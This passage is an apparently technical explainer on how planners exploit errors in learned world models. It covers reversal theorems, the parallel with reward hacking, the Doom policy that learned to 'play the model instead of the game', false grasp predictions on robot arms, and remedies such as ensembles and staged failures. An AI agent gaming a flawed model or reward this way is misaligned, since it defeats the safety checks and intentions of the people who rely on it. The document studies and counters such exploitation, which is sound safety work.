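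Researchers who verify probabilistic systems have studied similar bounds. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compares several definitions of when two random processes with slightly different transition probabilities count as nearly equivalent. For one definition, it shows that an existing bound on the difference in the probability of ever reaching a given state is tight. For typical systems, though, such bounds can be very pessimistic. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) derives bounds that approach 1 as time passes, while the real difference usually stays much smaller. One reason is that the bound assumes the largest possible error throughout, even for runs that have already reached the state in question. For example, it still counts model error after a robot has fallen off the ledge, when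 that error can no longer affect whether the robot falls.

### Why some plans end up in the wrong order

A planner compares plans, so it can still choose well with inaccurate values if the order is right. If the model overrated every plan by the same amount, for example, the planner's choice would not change. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore asks when a wrong model preserves the order. It calls two transition models exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

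$$J_r(\pi, P) > J_r(\pi', P) \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_r(\pi', \hat P) > J_r(\pi, \hat P).$$

This can happen on the ledge. Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the door by the short route, 0.9 for arriving later by the detour, and nothing if it falls. The short route's true value is $0.96^3 = 0.885$, less than the detour's. The learned slip rate raises its estimated value to 0.970, so the planner chooses it.

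The paper's main theorem states that such a reversal exists for every pair of models, subject to three conditions:

- Neither model is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.
- The models are not *equivalent*, meaning that they do not rank all the policies in the same order.
- The set of available policies contains an open subset. In other words, it includes some policy together with every policy obtained by changing its action probabilities slightly.

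The theorem's conclusion is stronger than its second condition. Models that rank policies differently might differ only in ties, where one model prefers $\pi$ to a second policy and the other model rates the two equally. The theorem rules this out. It also applies within any open subset of policies, however small. The set of all nearly optimal policies contains such a subset, so restricting the planner to good policies does not remove the problem. The set of all nearly deterministic policies also contains one.

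The proof uses slight changes to the policy. If the robot takes the ledge in a fraction $x$ of runs, its expected reward is $0.9 - 0.015x$ in reality and $0.9 + 0.070x$ under the learned model. Increasing $x$ lowers the real expected reward but raises the predicted one, so any two different values of $x$ form a reversed pair.

Most policies have many adjustable probabilities, and the gradient of the value points in the direction of fastest improvement in the space of policies. If the gradients for the two models point in different directions at some policy, then moving in some direction raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along that direction give two policies whose rankings under the two models are opposite.

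The remaining possibility is that the arrows point the same way throughout the open subset, wherever both have nonzero length. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and for such functions a pattern that holds on a small patch extends to the whole space. The arrows must then be aligned for all policies that give every action some probability. Any two of these policies with equal value under one model are joined by a path along which that value stays constant. Because the arrows are aligned, the other model's value is also constant along the path. The two models therefore rank all policies in the same order, which contradicts the assumption that they are not equivalent.

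This argument also shows that the theorem implies little about the size of the damage. If the arrows differ by one degree, the models disagree only in a narrow wedge of directions, and the resulting reversals may be tiny.

### The parallel with reward hacking

The definition follows an earlier one for reward hacking, in which an agent scores better on an imperfect reward function but worse on the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If it earns reward only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, some policies tie, but no pair reverses order.

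Skalse and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for rewards, which states that any two reward functions that are neither trivial nor equivalent are hackable on any policy set containing an open subset. Their proof uses the fact that a policy's value is the sum of its visit frequencies weighted by the rewards. These frequencies stay fixed when the reward changes, but they vary nonlinearly with the transition model, so the proof does not extend to transition models. The gradient argument proves both theorems.

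The two problems are still not interchangeable. For every case of model exploitation, one can construct a second reward function that produces the same reversal in the true world. But changing the transition model cannot always reproduce a reversal caused by changing the reward. If the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and each policy always presses one particular button, the transition model has no effect on any policy's value, so only a change in the reward can reverse the ranking.

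Reward functions and transition models also differ when the planner chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in this setting, every reward function has a substitute that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it and causes no reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their statement, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line, and shows that transition models have no such general guarantee.

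The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step, another never does, and the third earns it in only one of the states, so the third policy's value lies strictly between the other two under any transition model. All models therefore rank the policies identically, which makes every pair of models equivalent and leaves no pair that is imperfect but unexploitable. The guarantee fails here even though no model error can change how the planner ranks these policies. The paper leaves open which finite lists of policies allow models that differ in their rankings without reversing the order of any two policies.

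The simulation lemma gives a way to check a model's ranking of a finite list of candidate plans. If the model's value for each plan is off by at most $E$, and its value for one plan is more than $2E$ above its value for another, then the first plan is truly better. On the ledge, the error in the value of a three-step route is at most $1 - 0.97^3 = 0.087$, so a gap above 0.175 would be enough. The learned model's value for the short route is only 0.070 higher, so the lemma does not guarantee that the short route is better.

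### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Since small reversals are nearly unavoidable, the paper also sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. Adding the two margins shows that this requires a value error $E$ above $\varepsilon$. The paper's safe horizon is the longest effective horizon at which the tight bound on $E$ does not exceed $\varepsilon$. Solving for it gives

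$$H_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}.$$

For any effective horizon up to this length, no reversal can exceed the tolerance. If the tolerance is 1, the most reward the agent can earn in a single step, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. The longest safe horizon is then 11 steps for a model with $\delta = 0.01$, about 33 for $\delta = 0.001$, and 101 for $\delta = 0.0001$.

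A simpler rule, slightly stricter than the exact formula, is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. Under this rule, a horizon ten times longer requires a model with a hundredth of the error.

As with the simulation lemma, a longer horizon would break the guarantee in some worlds, so the formula is the best possible from $\delta$ alone. In a particular world, it can be far too conservative. The paper gives examples with three states and an effective horizon of 10, limited to policies with one adjustable probability. One pair of models has $\delta = 0.81$ and a largest reversal of 0.66, while another has $\delta = 0.64$ and a largest reversal of 4.35. The formula guarantees only that these reversals are at most 8.8 and 8.5, respectively. In these examples, $\delta$ is a poor guide to the size of the reversal, since the pair with the greater model error has the much smaller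 reversal.

Independent evidence supports using shorter horizons when a model is inaccurate. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, estimated a model of each from a limited number of short runs, and planned with various discount factors. They evaluated each resulting policy in the true world with an effective horizon of 100. Planning with a shorter horizon could produce better policies, and the best planning horizon tended to grow with the amount of data.

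They attribute this to overfitting. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is optimal under every transition model, barring ties. As the discount factor approaches 1, almost any policy can be optimal under some model, so errors in the estimated model can lead the planner to many more wrong policies.

A short horizon makes the planner rely less on the model's long-range predictions, but it also makes the planner largely ignore distant dangers. With an effective horizon of 11, a collision 50 steps ahead has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. That may be acceptable for a robot that can stop at any moment, but much less so for a machine whose early actions can make a later accident unavoidable.

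### What a reversal means for safety

The exploitability theorem shows that some pair of policies is in the wrong order, but not that the planner will choose a harmful plan. Both policies may be safe, or the search may never find either one. Skalse and colleagues give the same caveat about their own theorem, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Experiments are needed to show whether planners find the plans that a model overrates.

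A model can also cause a safety violation while ranking risks correctly. The short route is riskier than the detour under both the true and the learned slip rates, but the learned model puts the short route's risk below the limit when the true risk is above it. Whether a route meets a safety limit depends on the size of its constraint cost, so the simulation lemma is the more relevant result here.

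### Getting a bound for a neural network

The exploitability theorem and the safe horizon apply to worlds with finitely many states and actions. Robots have continuous positions and speeds, for which total variation distance is often a poor measure of model error. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this distance is 1, its maximum, whenever two predictions have no outcome in common, however close the outcomes are. If a robot arm always stops at exactly 30 centimetres and the model predicts 30.1, then $\delta = 1$. Many frozen-encoder models predict a single point, so they can have this problem.

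Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other. For the arm it is one millimetre. If the error at each step is at most $\Delta$, then for a fixed sequence of $n$ actions the error in the predicted state is at most

$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

The constant $K$ limits how much one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states. Only one of the two, the true dynamics or the learned model, needs a small $K$. With a one-millimetre error per step, the bound after 50 steps is 5 centimetres for $K = 1$. It is 1 centimetre for $K = 0.9$, where nearby states move closer together, and 1.16 metres for $K = 1.1$. So a modest change in stability matters more than a large improvement in the model's one-step accuracy.

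Their theorem converts an error in position into an error in value only if the reward changes gradually with the state. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact with an obstacle does not meet this condition. An engineer could instead use a cost that rises smoothly as the robot approaches the obstacle, but that cost would treat some harmless near misses as partly unsafe.

Even with a better measure of distance, the planner still needs to know the largest error over all states and actions, but training and testing measure an average. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve with a single input. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times the average.

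They also prove that when the function to be learned is itself a ReLU neural network of known size, the number of samples needed to guarantee a small error everywhere can grow exponentially with the number of inputs and with the number of layers. ReLU networks are a common type whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For one class of these networks with 15 inputs and seven layers, guaranteeing an error below about 0.001 everywhere would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. This holds for every training method, including those that choose each new sample based on earlier ones. The number of samples needed to keep the average error small grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

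The result is about the hardest function in the class, and the dynamics of a real robot arm may be much simpler. Knowing in advance that they are simple can make the problem manageable. For example, Berner and colleagues note that if the dynamics are close to a polynomial, fitting a polynomial first avoids the difficulty. But that knowledge has to come from physics or engineering, because a low test error alone does not show that the dynamics are simple in states the robot has never visited.

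## How a planner finds and uses the model's errors

A wrong model almost always misranks some policies, but whether a planner chooses an overrated plan depends on how it searches. Picking the highest-scoring plan from many candidates already favours plans the model overrates, and common planning methods can strengthen this tendency.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a planner compares plans that are all equally good, and the model's score for each plan contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The plan with the highest score is the one with the largest error. The more plans the planner compares, the larger that error tends to be.

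| Number of plans compared | Average error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ |

The model is right on average about each plan but wrong on average about the plan that wins.

The same thing happens with estimates of risk. On the ledge, a log of 100 steps has about a 9% chance of showing so few slips that the planner wrongly accepts the short route. If the building had ten such routes, each with its own log, the chance that at least one looked acceptable would be about 60%. With 50 routes, all of them too dangerous, a planner searching for a shortcut would have a 99% chance of finding one that looked acceptable.

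Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a study of planning for autonomous driving, prove a more general version. Let $J(a)$ be the model's score for plan $a$, $J^*(a)$ its true value and $e(a) = J(a) - J^*(a)$ the error. The planner chooses the plan $\hat a$ with the highest score, while $a^*$ is truly the best. Since $J(\hat a) \ge J(a^*)$, splitting each score into true value and error gives

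$$J^*(a^*) - J^*(\hat a) \;\le\; e(\hat a) - e(a^*).$$

The left side is the value lost by choosing the wrong plan. If the model is unbiased for every plan on a fixed list, $e(a^*)$ averages zero, so on average the model overestimates the chosen plan's value by at least the average loss. This result does not require normal distributions or independent errors. Decision analysts call the effect the optimizer's curse.

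Overrating the winning plan does no harm by itself. If the errors are equally large for all plans and some plans are better than others, a high score is still evidence of a good plan, and comparing more plans improves the choice on average. Overrating becomes a problem when the model is much less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose 1,000 plans resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while ten unfamiliar plans have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all the plans are equally good, one of the ten unfamiliar plans gets the highest score about 99% of the time. If the unfamiliar plans are all worse by 0.5, this still happens about 90% of the time.

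### How three planning methods move towards errors

The cross-entropy method repeats this selection many times. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical configuration in which each round keeps the best 30 of 300 action sequences and the search runs for 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 rollouts per plan. If all the plans in the first round were equally good, the model's scores for the 30 highest-scoring plans would be too high by 1.75σ on average.

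A neural network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so when the model overrates one plan, it tends to overrate similar plans too. The second round samples around the overrated plans and keeps those with even larger errors. If similar plans had unrelated errors, the second round could not build on the first. Over 30 rounds, the search can follow a growing error just as it would follow a real improvement. Where errors grow with distance from the data, this takes the search outside the training support.

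Yin and colleagues compared two planners on 24 tasks in which a simulated pusher moves a T-shaped block to a goal. One planner carried out the candidate plan with the best score, and 35.4% of its planned five-step movements lay outside the range of the training data. The model predicted a median distance of 0.132 from the goal in the encoder's feature space, but the states the plans actually reached had a median distance of 0.535. The other planner, the cross-entropy method, carries out the average of its best candidates. Only 0.7% of its planned movements lay outside the range, and its predicted and actual median distances nearly matched (0.075 and 0.081). It solved 21 of the 24 tasks, while the first planner solved six. Averaging probably explains much of the difference, but the two planners also adapt their sampling differently.

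Gradient-based planning starts from a complete plan and calculates how the predicted score would change with each action. It then shifts all the actions in the direction of fastest improvement and repeats. That direction is the sum of two parts:

$$\nabla J = \nabla J^* + \nabla e.$$

The first part leads towards better plans, and the second towards plans that the model overrates more. At the best plan, if no limit on the actions is in the way, the first part is zero, so the second moves the planner away from it. For example, a plan might have one adjustable number $x$, a true value of $-\tfrac12 k x^2$ and an error of $gx$. The best choice is $x = 0$, but the planner settles at $x = g/k$, where the true value is lower by $g^2/(2k)$ and the model overrates the plan by twice that amount. The planner goes furthest wrong where the true value is flat (small $k$) and the error is steep (large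 $g$).

Training a policy on imagined rollouts uses far more of them. The learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to high predicted rewards, so once a rollout reaches an error that inflates the predicted reward, later rollouts concentrate around it. If the model stays fixed during this training, the error inflates the predicted reward every time. The trained policy learns to exploit the error and repeats this in every similar situation, whereas an agent that searches at every decision has to find the error again each time, and a new observation may reveal that its last plan failed.

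### Exploits in a video game and on a robot arm

The best-known early case is in Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They recorded play from a version of the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs for as long as possible, and used the recordings to train a world model to predict the next frame and whether the player dies. They then trained a small policy entirely inside the learned game. In the longer version, *World Models* (2018), they reasoned that a sufficiently accurate and complete model should be able to replace the real environment.

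When the model's predictions contained little randomness, the policy learned to move in ways that kept the monsters in the learned game from shooting, which does not work in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later account, describes this as playing the model instead of the game. The policy exploited a prediction about survival, so the same behavior would defeat a safety requirement that relied on the model to predict deaths.

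Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, so that exploits no longer worked reliably. In this more random model, the player sometimes died for no visible reason. The resulting policy survived for an average of 1,092 time steps in the real game, where surviving 750 counts as success. The extra randomness affects all predictions, including those the model already gets right, and one can find out how much is enough only by testing in the real game.

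In a more recent example, a simulated robot arm has to pick up a cube and carry it to a goal. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a small network to improve the arm's plans step by step, using a world model's predicted outcome and the gradient of that outcome. The network trained on about three million imagined tasks while the world model stayed fixed. With goals 25 steps away, the arm succeeded in 92.7% of tests, but an arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of them.

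Sommer and Schilling then inspected the failures. In some, the gripper missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. They had already limited each action to 2.5 standard deviations of the actions in the training data. Limiting single actions does not rule out such plans, because a series of ordinary movements can end with the gripper closing beside the cube.

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error with a thin wine bottle. The model predicted grasps that did not happen, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Such errors may be especially likely when predicting contact, because a hit and a near miss can look almost the same in an image. Confusing them therefore adds little to the training loss, even though they lead to very different results.

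A wrong model can cause an accident without the planner exploiting its errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath because its software did not represent the person there. This serious model error could have caused the accident without any search for high scores.

### Why accuracy scores miss the problem

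Engineers usually judge a model by its average prediction error, or by how well it predicts rewards. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether reward accuracy is a good guide to how well a model predicts the effects of actions. The test used five published sizes of TD-MPC2, an agent that plans in a latent space, on a task where a simulated cheetah must run fast. For each size, Vakalis fitted a simple readout that recovers physical quantities from the latent state. The model then predicted the result of a sequence of actions, and Vakalis compared the quantities read from that prediction with those in the simulator after the same actions.

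The agent generally earned less total reward when this error was larger. Across the five models, the rank correlation was −0.90, so ranking them by error reverses their ranking by reward except for one neighbouring pair. The error in predicting rewards stayed between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model was nearly the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting what actions do. Its performance collapsed, yet someone choosing among the five by reward accuracy could easily have picked it.

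The correlation comes from five related models on one task, so it is a warning sign rather than a general law. It also doesn't show that the errors caused the poor performance.

Training on rewards did not prevent the problem either. Vakalis compared TD-MPC2, which is trained on rewards, with LeWorldModel, which learns to predict video without them. LeWorldModel's error was less than half as large. Because the two models take different inputs, the comparison shows only that training on rewards does not guarantee accurate predictions about actions.

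A model can score poorly on this test because its latent state lacks the relevant information, or because it has the information but changes it wrongly when the agent acts. Vakalis separated these causes with matched interventions, which start the simulator and the model from the same state, give both the same actions for five steps, and compare the effect on one quantity, such as the cheetah's speed. The comparison counts only if the readout can recover that quantity from real starting states and detect the real effect of the actions.

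The table gives $R^2$, a measure of accuracy that is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than assuming that the actions have no effect, and negative for anything worse. The column for real outcomes shows the best the readout could do with perfect predictions.

| Model and task | Versions tested | $R^2$ from real outcomes | $R^2$ from imagined outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, running cheetah | 3 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
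| PreJEPA, running cheetah | 5 | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| LeWorldModel, finger spinning an object | 3 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

For the cheetah, all three versions of LeWorldModel did far worse than a model that ignores the actions. Their predicted change in the whole latent state still pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the part of the change that represents speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. An average over the whole latent state would hide this error because speed accounts for only a small part of the state, but a planner that selects for speed depends on that part.

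The severe failure did not recur in the second model family, PreJEPA, which predicts in the feature space of a frozen image encoder. PreJEPA shrank the effects of actions towards zero instead of reversing or exaggerating them. This is safer in one respect, since the model predicts little benefit from any action, but it also gives the planner little basis for choosing between actions. On the spinning task, only one of three versions of LeWorldModel failed severely, although they differed only in their random training seed. In every case, the imagined outcomes were less accurate than the real ones under the same readout.

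The tests cover two simulated tasks, with one quantity in each and a horizon of five steps, and do not show whether a planner would exploit the errors. LeWorldModel did better than TD-MPC2 in the first comparison but failed badly with matched interventions, so a good score on one test of predicting actions does not guarantee a good score on another. A developer would have to test the quantity that the safety requirement limits, over the horizon that the planner uses.

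### When the search is to blame

A plan can fail because of a poor search rather than a bad model. Yin and colleagues call a failure a search error if another planner could avoid it with the same model, scoring rule and number of rollouts, and a model error if no such planner could. Nobody can test every possible planner, but the failures that one better planner avoids under those conditions give a minimum number of search errors.

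DINO-WM and two similar models take actions in groups of five. In the training data for the block-pushing task, the actions within a group are usually similar. Yin and colleagues found that the standard planner samples all five independently, so the actions largely cancel out. The average action in a sampled group has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the training data. As a result, the planner rarely tries a sustained push. They changed the planner to sample one action per group and hold it for all five steps.

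Across 1,188 test runs with three models and three tasks, the new search reduced failures from 135 to 61. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore search errors, with a lower bound of 38% at 95% confidence. On one navigation task, the new search removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while replacing its predictor with a newer model's removed only two.

Model exploitation could still be common despite this result, because a failure counts as a search error if the planner returned an overrated plan that a different planner would have avoided. In the block-pushing measurements, the standard planner never left the range of the training data, which suggests that it mostly missed good plans there. But holding actions for five steps also makes it easier to reach extreme plans. With the planner that executes its single best candidate, this change reduced block-pushing successes from 52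 to 34 out of 96.

The scoring rule can also be at fault, which Yin and colleagues count as part of the model error. Sommer and Schilling prove that scoring plans by their distance from the encoded goal can be misleading even if every prediction is exact. Stretching the latent space along one axis and adjusting the predictor to match leaves the predictions just as accurate but can change which of two goals is closer.

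They also tested this in a world of two rooms joined by a doorway, where a goal just behind the wall may be a long walk away. For goals 100 steps away, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 13.3% of runs when it scored plans by distance, and in 73.0% when it used a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining with the same world model. With a second world model, the learned estimate did not help, and success went from 52.0% to 49.3%.

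### Retraining on the planner's own failures

A direct remedy for exploitation is to carry out the planner's preferred plans, record the results and add them to the training data. This corrects the model where the planner relies on it most. Sommer and Schilling ran their cube planners for 3,600 new episodes in the simulator and mixed the results in equal parts with the original data. They then trained the world model further and retrained the planner.

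| World model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% |

Failures fell by about a third with the first model and by more than half with the second. LeWorldModel also made far fewer false predictions of a successful grasp. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds for each model and reported the round that did better in separate validation tests. The first round did better for LeWorldModel and the second for PLDM, so more rounds are not always better. After retraining, the planner optimises against a new model with its own errors, and Sommer and Schilling leave open when it will start exploiting errors again.

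The method learns from the planner's failures, so a real machine has to carry out a bad plan at least once before the data can correct the error. That may be acceptable when the result is a dropped cube, but not when it is a collision with a person. Collecting the failures in a simulator avoids the danger, but only works if the simulator reproduces the relevant physics correctly, in which case it is a better model than the one the planner uses.

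### Staging failures in advance

Records of competent driving contain few crashes, so a model trained on them has little basis for predicting what follows a mistake. Qu and colleagues therefore staged failures in a driving simulator, using 13 partly trained drivers and adding random disturbances to their steering, throttle and brakes. They also scripted mistakes for an expert driving program, such as braking too late, but only where the expert could still stop in time. The expert program labelled every state with the action it would have taken, whoever was driving. The expert had 1,669 collisions in ten million steps, while the partly trained drivers had 28,629 in about the same number.

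Recorded crashes can still mislead a planner. Drivers often brake hard just before a collision, so a model trained to predict collisions can learn that braking makes them more likely. A planner that minimised this predicted risk would avoid braking in an emergency. Qu and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the predicted risk rose with harder braking. This builds in the assumption that harder braking does not raise the risk, which is not always true because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. They switched the penalty off for part of the training in a second simulator, where the other cars do not react.

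With the staged data alone, the planner still hit other vehicles 28.3 times and pedestrians 12.7 times per 100 kilometres, even with a penalty on predicted collisions. After another 28 hours of simulated driving, during which the model also learned from the planner's own mistakes, these rates fell to 20.6 and 8.8. The overall driving score did not improve in the two towns where the planner had not driven during this stage.

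Pedestrian accidents were relatively rare in the data, so Qu and colleagues staged more of them and retrained the system. The rates fell to 16.0 and 5.5. The first is still about one collision with a vehicle every six kilometres, even though the system has a bird's-eye view of the traffic that a real car would not have.

Staging lets the failures happen where they do no harm, but it requires a simulator or a test track, an expert that can label any state, and enough foresight to stage the right mistakes. If nobody anticipates a type of accident and the weak drivers do not happen to cause it, the model is not trained on it.

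### Correcting the model with human judgement

People can often recognise an impossible prediction without knowing how to do the task. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose showing a person two imagined transitions and asking which is more realistic. The question must be about realism because someone asked which path is better may choose a predicted shortcut through a wall, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

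For two single transitions $A$ and $B$, to which the model gives probabilities $\hat P_A$ and $\hat P_B$, the method assumes that

$$\Pr(\text{the person prefers } A) = \frac{\hat P_A}{\hat P_A + \hat P_B}.$$

Suppose the gripper misses a cube, and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the cube attaching itself to the gripper anyway and 0.1 to it staying on the table. The formula then predicts that only one person in ten would find it more realistic for the cube to stay on the table. If people consistently choose that outcome, training raises the probability the model gives it. The algorithm, RENEW, saves effort by asking people mostly about states where the model is uncertain.

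In a simulated 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 targeted comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for the same number of untargeted comparisons. The method is much less efficient for training a model from scratch, which took about a million comparisons to reach accuracy similar to training on 1,000 real transitions.

The evidence is preliminary. A program with access to the true transitions, rather than people, answered the questions, and the test environments were small. The experiments also measured prediction errors and uncertainty but did not test whether a planner exploited the repaired model less. The method needs no real failures, but people must be able to see the model's errors. They would easily notice a cube floating after a missed grasp, but not a slip rate of 0.01 instead of 0.04, because a single slip or safe step looks realistic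 under either rate.

### Searching close to a trusted policy

Another remedy leaves the model unchanged and restricts the search. V-JEPA 2 caps the length of each movement. Crosby and colleagues start from an existing policy, which normally controls the robot while a separate network monitors its progress. If progress stalls, a planner uses the cross-entropy method to search for a short correction to the action that the policy proposes. It varies this action only along combinations of movements that are common in the recorded data, then returns control to the policy.

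The planner raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5% across 3,000 simulated trials. It prevented 369 failures but caused 102 runs to fail that would have succeeded without it. In a comparison on four of the ten tasks, sampling smooth but otherwise random variations instead reduced the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. A real robot opened a lunchbox in 40% of 120 trials without the planner and 60% of 50 trials with it. Crosby and colleagues note that their sampling method reduces model exploitation but does not eliminate it.

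The approach needs a policy that is already fairly competent, because the planner can only make corrections near what the policy would do. It also needs failed runs to train the monitor. Crosby and colleagues trained it on 200 runs of the policy for each simulated task, and on average more than a quarter of such runs fail.

Adding the trusted plan to the list of candidates gives limited protection, because the scores come from the model and a worse plan can be chosen if the model overrates it. Qu and colleagues include the trusted plan in their driving planner and prove that the best candidate always scores at least as high. But without the penalty on predicted collisions, their planner ran 5.7 red lights per 100 kilometres, compared with 1.3 for the trusted policy driving alone.

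## How ensembles of models are used to restrain a planner

A planner that exploits model errors cannot distinguish a good plan from an overrated one. Staged failures, human judgements and trusted policies supply that information from outside the model. Engineers can also use the original data to identify plans that may be overrated. They train several networks on the same task and steer the planner away from plans on which the networks' predictions disagree.

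### Two kinds of variance

The usual choice is the probabilistic ensemble. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, use one with five networks in their planning algorithm, PETS. Because the resampling allows repeats, each network never sees about 37% of the recorded transitions. If the next state $s'$ is a single number, the loss on one transition for a network that predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ is

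$$\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2.$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but raises the second term. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error. So if the mean fits the data well, the predicted variance ends up close to the variance due to randomness in the outcomes.

The loss pushes all the networks towards the same predictions where there is data, but nothing makes them agree elsewhere, so they tend to extrapolate differently. One way to encourage these differences is to resample the data. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead starts four networks from different random parameters and feeds them the data in different orders.

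Suppose we pick one of $N$ networks at random and draw a prediction from it. The variance of that prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}, \qquad \bar\mu = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mu_i .$$

For example, five networks might predict how far a robot slides after braking, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. On a dry floor, where the robot has practised, their means are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. The aleatoric part of the variance is 0.01 and the epistemic part is 0.004. On a wet floor, which is missing from the training data, the means are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 metres. The aleatoric part is still 0.01, but the epistemic part rises to 0.08.

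In practice, the aleatoric part might not stay at 0.01. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data. Researchers therefore usually use the spread of the means to detect unfamiliar states. That spread reflects only a lack of data. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a model too simple for the dynamics stays wrong however much data it is trained on, and networks with the same limitation can make the same wrong prediction.

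### Predicting with every member

PETS searches for actions with the cross-entropy method. It predicts many rollouts for each candidate plan, using one of the five networks for each step, and scores the plan by its average predicted reward. One version picks a new network at every step, while another keeps the same network for the whole rollout.

In the earlier door example, suppose one network has learned that the door always opens and another that it never does. If each rollout switches networks at every step, the robot is almost certain to get home, which is the same mistake the averaged model makes. If each rollout keeps one network throughout, the robot ends up stuck for good in half of them, which is the correct probability. Most later methods nevertheless switch at every step.

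On a simulated running cheetah, PETS performed comparably to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm without a world model, with an eighth of the data. But its planner averages the networks' predicted returns without penalising disagreement, so a single overoptimistic network can determine which plan it chooses. If four networks predict a return of 10 for a plan and the fifth predicts 40, the average is 16, and the planner chooses this plan over one for which all five predict 15.

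### Short rollouts from real states

MBPO, the algorithm introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), limits how far model errors can build up when it trains a policy on imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a state the agent has really visited and lasts only a few steps. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step, the misplaced share is at most 4.9% after five steps but could be 63% after 100.

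Short rollouts restrain the policy without measuring disagreement among the models. At any point in training, all rollouts have the same length, which grows on a fixed schedule, even though the model may be accurate in some states and poor in others. Training the policy still requires an estimate of the reward beyond the end of each rollout, and that estimate can be wrong.

Janner and colleagues prove that their kind of algorithm can improve the policy at every round, but they describe the analysis as overly pessimistic in practice. Taken literally, the analysis implies that real data is always preferable to data generated by the model. They justify using the model by also measuring how well it generalises, so the case for short rollouts is partly empirical.

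### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Penalties matter most in offline learning, where the agent has only recorded data and cannot correct the model by trying its plans. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, keep MBPO's short rollouts but replace the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

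Their guarantee starts from the identity behind the simulation lemma. Applying that identity repeatedly along a rollout gives

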